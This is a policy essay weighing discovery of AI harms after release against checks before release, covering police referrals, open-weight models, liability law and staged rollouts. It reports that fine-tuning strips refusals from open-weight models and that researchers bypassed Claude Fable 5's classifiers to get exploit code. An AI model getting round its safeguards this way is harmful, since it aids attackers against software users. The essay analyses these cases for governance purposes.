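Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's reviewers see 50,000 accounts a year with violent content, and that 20 of the users will later attack someone. If the company reported all 50,000, it would report about 2,500 harmless people for every attacker. A stricter rule might select 800 accounts, close to OpenAI's current yearly pace, and include 10 of the attackers. The company would then report 79 harmless people for every attacker and miss the other 10.

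A referral to the police can lead to a brief visit or to prison. In Brazil, police arrested a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly told ChatGPT for two months about plans to attack police officers and kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI had told the FBI, which informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says that he is not guilty and that OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

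The chatbot's replies could matter a great deal, because a threatening message means something different if it continues a story that the chatbot helped to write. Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, reports that experts question the limits of such evidence and stress the need to examine the whole conversation. The man has been released but remains under restrictions, so his release doesn't settle whether the police saved a child's life or jailed him for things he would never have done.

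OpenAI cites this case to support its claim that referrals are disrupting violent plots. But the man was released on August 13 after 54 days, so he must have been detained in June, and the referral probably wasn't among the 200 from July to September. Rijo points out that OpenAI has not disclosed how many of those referrals led to arrests or charges, which countries received them, or how the total compares with earlier quarters.

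Geist argues for more transparency instead of more reporting to the police. Transparency would help because people outside OpenAI need data on outcomes to tell whether its threshold for reporting users is too high or too low. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing this data. The most useful figures would be the share of referrals that police found credible and the number of attacks by people whom OpenAI had flagged but not reported.

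Some cases may not need the police. OpenAI can alert parents who have linked their account to their child's if its system and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. In April it announced a similar option for adults, who could choose someone for the company to contact. A relative can often judge whether a message was serious, and a mistaken alert to a relative does much less damage than one to the police. But these alerts work only if someone has set them up beforehand, and a person planning violence is unlikely to do so.

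### Open-weight models cannot be recalled

OpenAI's bans, classifiers and usage records are separate from its models and run on computers it controls. They don't apply when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer. The downloaded model keeps any refusals the developer trained into it, but the user can remove these by fine-tuning, that is, by training the model further on new examples.

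*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways of governing AI models while they are in use and found that 15 had a technical basis in commercial products. But the ratings cover models served by major commercial providers and hold only if the company running the model cooperates. The paper also concludes that fine-tuning removes safeguards inside the model, while controls outside it can survive.

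Those outside controls depend on where the model runs. If a cloud company hosts it, that company can check requests and close accounts, even though the developer can't. Ansari discusses proposals for cloud companies to verify their customers and keep records. Verification and record-keeping are easier with a customer who rents thousands of chips for months to train a model than with people who send millions of small requests to a finished one. Smaller, compressed models can run on consumer hardware, where no host can check requests.

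The same lack of records makes it hard to know how many people use open-weight models, or what they use them for. One download may serve thousands of people or sit unused on a disk. Investigators may be unable to tie a crime to a private copy unless they seize the computer or the criminal talks about it. A small number of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that misuse is rare.

The history of deepfakes suggests that harm from freely available tools can last. In the analysis by Abraham and colleagues, the adjusted level of deepfake incidents had not fallen back three and a half years after it rose. Commercial apps probably account for some of those incidents, so we can't attribute the whole rise to open projects.

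Discovering a dangerous use of an open-weight model can still help people defend themselves. A bank that learns of scams with cloned voices can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, and a software company can fix the flaws a model has learned to exploit. The model's developer can also build the next version differently.

These defenders can get advance warning if a dangerous ability appears in closed models first. If open-weight models gain the same ability *L* months later, and the closed model's developer takes *T* months to discover the dangerous use, defenders have *L* − *T* months to prepare. For example, if the lag is nine months and discovery takes three, they have six months. If discovery takes nine months, they have none. They also have less time if open-weight models catch up faster.

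Supporters of open-weight models reply that openness lets outsiders find flaws the developer has missed. Open-source software offers some evidence. Anyone can read curl's code, and outsiders found many real flaws in it in 2026. Closed systems are harder to check. The researchers who attacked Clio's privacy protections had to use their own copy, and Anthropic could answer that the real system was much harder to attack. Open-weight models also let a hospital use AI without sending patients' records to another company.

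But finding a flaw reduces harm only if the people running the software install the fix. Curl's users have good reason to install it, because the flaw puts their own data at risk, while a fraudster who uses a copy of a model to write convincing scam messages has no reason to replace it with one that refuses.

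## When is discovery after release enough, and when is a check before release needed?

Discovery after release is usually enough when a danger grows slowly, somebody can see it, and the company can undo it. A check before release matters most when the first case could be a catastrophe, or when nobody can withdraw the model later, as with an open-weight model. For dangers in between, a company can release a model in stages, starting with a few trusted users.

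### Safety rules or lawsuits

A government can make companies careful by setting safety rules that they must meet before they start, or by letting victims sue for damages after an accident. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations that favour one or the other: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. A required check before release is one such safety rule. Lawsuits depend on discovery after release, because people can't sue over a harm until someone notices it.

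Lawsuits leave the choice of precautions to the company, which is an advantage if the company understands the risk best. An AI developer usually knows far more about its model than officials do, but governments have secret information about weapons and foreign hackers that developers lack. A US executive order of June 2026 includes a classified process for testing advanced models, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Neither developers nor governments know in advance what uses millions of people will find for a model.

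The threat of damages is weak if the harm could exceed everything the company owns. It is also weak if victims can't trace the harm to the company, as in many AI-assisted frauds. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put both problems into one formula. Let *x* be what a company spends on precautions, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm. Society would want the company to choose the *x* that minimises

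*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

But if the company has assets *y*, and victims sue with probability *q*, it will minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a $200 million safeguard would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected saving is $1 billion, so the safeguard is well worth buying. But the developer has only $100 billion to lose, and there is only a 50% chance that anyone could trace the disaster to its model. Its own expected saving is 0.001 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $50 million, a quarter of the safeguard's price, so a developer that cared only about money would not buy it.

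Courts can partly correct for harms that never lead to a lawsuit by awarding higher damages in the cases that do. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that if only one victim in ten sues, tenfold damages restore the incentive to take care. This could work for fraud or bad medical advice, but not for a disaster whose ordinary damages would already bankrupt the company.

Lawsuits cost little until something goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to spend money checking products that would never have hurt anyone. Once victims sue, though, legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives, according to estimates Shavell cites. Few companies build the most capable AI models, so inspecting those models need not require a huge agency. The bigger drawback of a check before release is probably that it delays everyone who would have used the model harmlessly.

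Shavell found that a combination of rules and lawsuits is often best. A regulator that can't measure each company's risk has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. If victims can also sue, the standard can be lower, because the riskier companies have a reason to do more than it requires. This advantage disappears when the threat of damages is very weak, as it is for a catastrophe, so preventing one depends almost entirely on the rule.

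### How much harm a delay allows

The value of fast discovery depends on how the harm grows. Suppose a dangerous use harms 10 people a day. If effective action comes 25 days after the first harm, the use harms 250 people, and halving the delay would spare 125 of them.

Now suppose the use spreads, perhaps because people share instructions online, and the total number of cases doubles every three days. If there are 10 cases at the start, there will be 10 × 2^(*t*/3) after *t* days. In 15 days, the total doubles five times, from 10 to 320. Acting three days sooner would halve that total.

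The table compares both patterns with a single attack that harms 10,000 people on the first day.

| Delay before effective action | Steady, 10 cases a day | Starts at 10 and doubles every 3 days | One attack on the first day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 days | 30 | 20 | 10,000 |
| 15 days | 150 | 320 | 10,000 |
| 25 days | 250 | about 3,200 | 10,000 |
| 30 days | 300 | about 10,000 | 10,000 |

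Faster discovery reduces the steady harm, and it reduces the spreading harm far more. It doesn't help the victims of the single attack, although it might prevent a second attack. The doubling column is realistic only for the early weeks, because real growth eventually slows as the method runs out of new users or victims.

A gate is worth its cost if

(chance that the danger exists) × (chance that the check finds it) × (harm it would otherwise do) > cost of the check

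Suppose checking a model for a month costs the developer and its potential customers $100 million. A scam that takes $10,000 from each of 10 people a day would cost victims $2.5 million in 25 days, so even a perfect check would not be worth a month's delay to prevent that scam alone. But if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion disaster, a check with a 50% chance of finding the danger would save $500 million on average, which is worth the delay.

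Some checks take much less than a month. A tester would have needed only a few minutes to test whether Grok would undress a person in a photograph, so the case for running that test before launch was very strong, even though the harm was not catastrophic.

A check before release does not help against a danger that no tester has thought of, however severe the harm would be. Better monitoring reduces the harm, and so the need for a check before release, but only for dangers that take time to cause harm.

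### Pace, visibility and reversibility

The table applies these distinctions to dangers from earlier sections. The last column is a judgment about which protection should come first, but most of these dangers need more than one.

| Danger | Pace | Who can see it | Can anyone undo it? | First protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT flatters its users | Immediate and widespread | Many users | Mostly, by restoring the old model | Discovery after release |
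| A network of fake dating profiles | Weeks or months | The AI company; victims find out late | Victims may not get their money back | Usage monitoring |
| Grok undresses people in photographs | Explosive within days | Anyone | X can withdraw the feature but not every copy | A quick check before launch |
| Teenagers become dependent on a chatbot | Months | The child and the company | Sometimes, but not after a death | Limits for minors from the start, then monitoring |
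| Agents steal a company's data | Hours | The AI company and perhaps the victim | No | Automatic blocks, ready at release |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Possibly a single attack | Perhaps nobody until the attack | No | A gate |

A fast harm can be easier to limit if it is visible. X could have limited the harm from Grok, for example, if it had acted on the first complaints. A slow harm that goes unnoticed may do more damage than a fast, visible one, as fenfluramine did during its two decades on the American market.

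A developer can't monitor or recall an open-weight model, so it has reason to test such a model more strictly than an equally capable one that it runs itself, and to repeat the tests with the safeguards removed.

### Should AI models need approval, as drugs do?

Some advocates want a regulator to approve the most capable models before release, as the FDA approves drugs. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who observed that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A company that can't sell a product without good evidence will pay for the research. The institute also argues that fines are a weak substitute, because rich technology companies budget for them.

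The history of drug regulation supports this argument, because the United States tried relying on discovery after release and gave it up. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* describes the American salesman Clark Stanley, whose "snake oil" turned out in 1916 to be mainly mineral oil. The government fined him $20. At that time it could inspect most drugs and remove them from sale, but could not require approval first. After a series of crises, it began requiring review before sale in the 1930s and proof that a drug works in 1962.

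Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that the same system would suit AI as it stood when they wrote. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to refuse. The combination works for drugs partly because a company always has another drug on the way and wants to keep the regulator's trust. But it also depends on conditions that AI meets poorly:

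- **A fixed product.** A drug is a particular molecule. Customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear how large a change should require fresh approval.
- **Known risks.** Drug testers know to look for liver damage and how to measure it. Nobody has a comparable list for AI. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming with the stress tests that banking regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices.
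- **Visible development.** A drug that fails its trials sits on a shelf and harms nobody, whereas somebody could steal an unreleased model. A developer may also be able to build or modify one without the regulator knowing.

A check at release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, because the model mainly responsible had not yet been released. But testing has improved since 2024, for example through OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations.

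Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. Training the largest models takes so much computing power that regulators might be able to detect it, and a small number of developers is easier to supervise. They suggest learning from lighter rules first, such as reporting duties. But they admit that this gradual approach has a serious weakness for catastrophic risks, because society may not recover from the event that shows stricter rules were needed. They accept that those risks may need stricter rules from the start. This brings them much closer to advocates of approval, whose case rests mostly on the same risks.

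Other critics object to the delay and expense. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a general-purpose model could do more damage than delaying a medicine, because the model might have helped the whole economy. It adds that large companies can afford lawyers and long delays, while start-ups and university laboratories can't. Both are strong objections to checking every model before release, but they are weaker against a check that applies only to models with a specified dangerous ability, especially if customers can keep using the previous model in the meantime.

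Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that some harms, such as emotional dependence or the loss of a skill, build up over months of use, so testing individual answers before release can't detect them. They want outside bodies to keep testing models after release and to compare each age group with its own normal pattern. An average over all users could hide a problem, because a long session may be a sign of healthy interest in an adult but of dependence in a teenager.

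They are right about tests of single answers, but a developer could also follow volunteers for several months before release, as drug companies do. However, a newer model might replace the one in the trial before the trial ended. Monitoring avoids this problem by studying people who are already using the product, but it lets some of them come to harm first. Williams and Scurrell would also keep tests before release, and would add experts in child development and ageing, and simulated users of different ages, to the teams that test models.

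US policy falls somewhere between these positions. The June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework under which the government may get up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to create a licensing requirement. Ten days after the president signed the order, the government used a different power to take two models off the market.

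### Claude Mythos, from restricted to general release

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme. The company had warned that the model could find and exploit flaws in critical software. The selected organisations were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers could get a similar tool.

In June, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which used classifiers to block dangerous requests about hacking and biology and passed those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 lacked those classifiers and, according to Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), was available only to customers who already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic thus staged the release by type of user as well as by time, giving the public most of the model's abilities and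 trusted defenders the rest.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives these dates for what followed:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners |
| June 12 | The US government bars foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic can't check nationality quickly, so it suspends both for everyone |
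| June 26 | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the restrictions |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

The government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

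According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. The Amazon technique was not one either, and Anthropic reports that much weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is correct, the tests missed a way around the safeguards but not a serious new danger. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion. It says that government researchers also judged the safeguards extremely strong, though their judgment evidently did not settle the matter before the suspension.

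The suspension was fast but crude. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was withdrawing both models, which took them away from software defenders as well as possible attackers. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Without a published standard, neither a check before release nor a recall afterward gives developers much idea what to test for.

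Anthropic has proposed a way to rate jailbreaks that could become part of such a standard. Each jailbreak would be scored on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if weaker models can do the same. An independent body should do the scoring, because a developer will be tempted to rate its own failures as minor. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and fair procedures.

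### What limited access can reveal

The Glasswing partners could learn much more about how well a model finds flaws by using it on real software than from a laboratory exercise. Anthropic could also learn from their ordinary work what legitimate security research looks like, so that its classifiers block less of it.

But the partners were poorly placed to discover how the public would misuse the model. They were using it to protect their own systems, so they had little reason to try fraud or disguise an attack. Defenders using Mythos 5 also don't test the classifiers that Fable 5 depends on, because Mythos 5 doesn't have them. Williams and Scurrell point out that Glasswing's published members are a small number of security-focused organisations, without experts in medicine or child development. Anthropic would learn almost nothing from Glasswing about how a lonely teenager might use the same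 model.

The number of users matters too. If one user in 100,000 would think of a certain dangerous use, a random group of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including such a person. Trusted partners are not chosen at random, so the chance is probably even lower for criminal uses.

A later stage with more varied users would reveal more and still limit the damage. Suppose a dangerous use harms one user in a million each day and takes 25 days to discover and stop. If the company releases the model to 100 million people at once, 2,500 are harmed. If it admits only a million for the first 25 days, about 25 are harmed. Those cases should be enough for investigators to find a pattern if victims or the company's monitoring can recognise the harm.

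The first stage has to last as long as discovery takes. If the company opened the model to all 100 million people after 10 days, about 1,510 people would come to harm, 1,500 of them in the last 15 days. A month may be long enough to notice a new scam, but dependence on a chatbot could take a year to show, and few companies will hold back a model for that long. For a weapon that could kill thousands, even a small first stage is too large if it includes one person who wants to use it. The company then has to choose the first users by who they are and keep everyone else out until its safeguards have passed a test.
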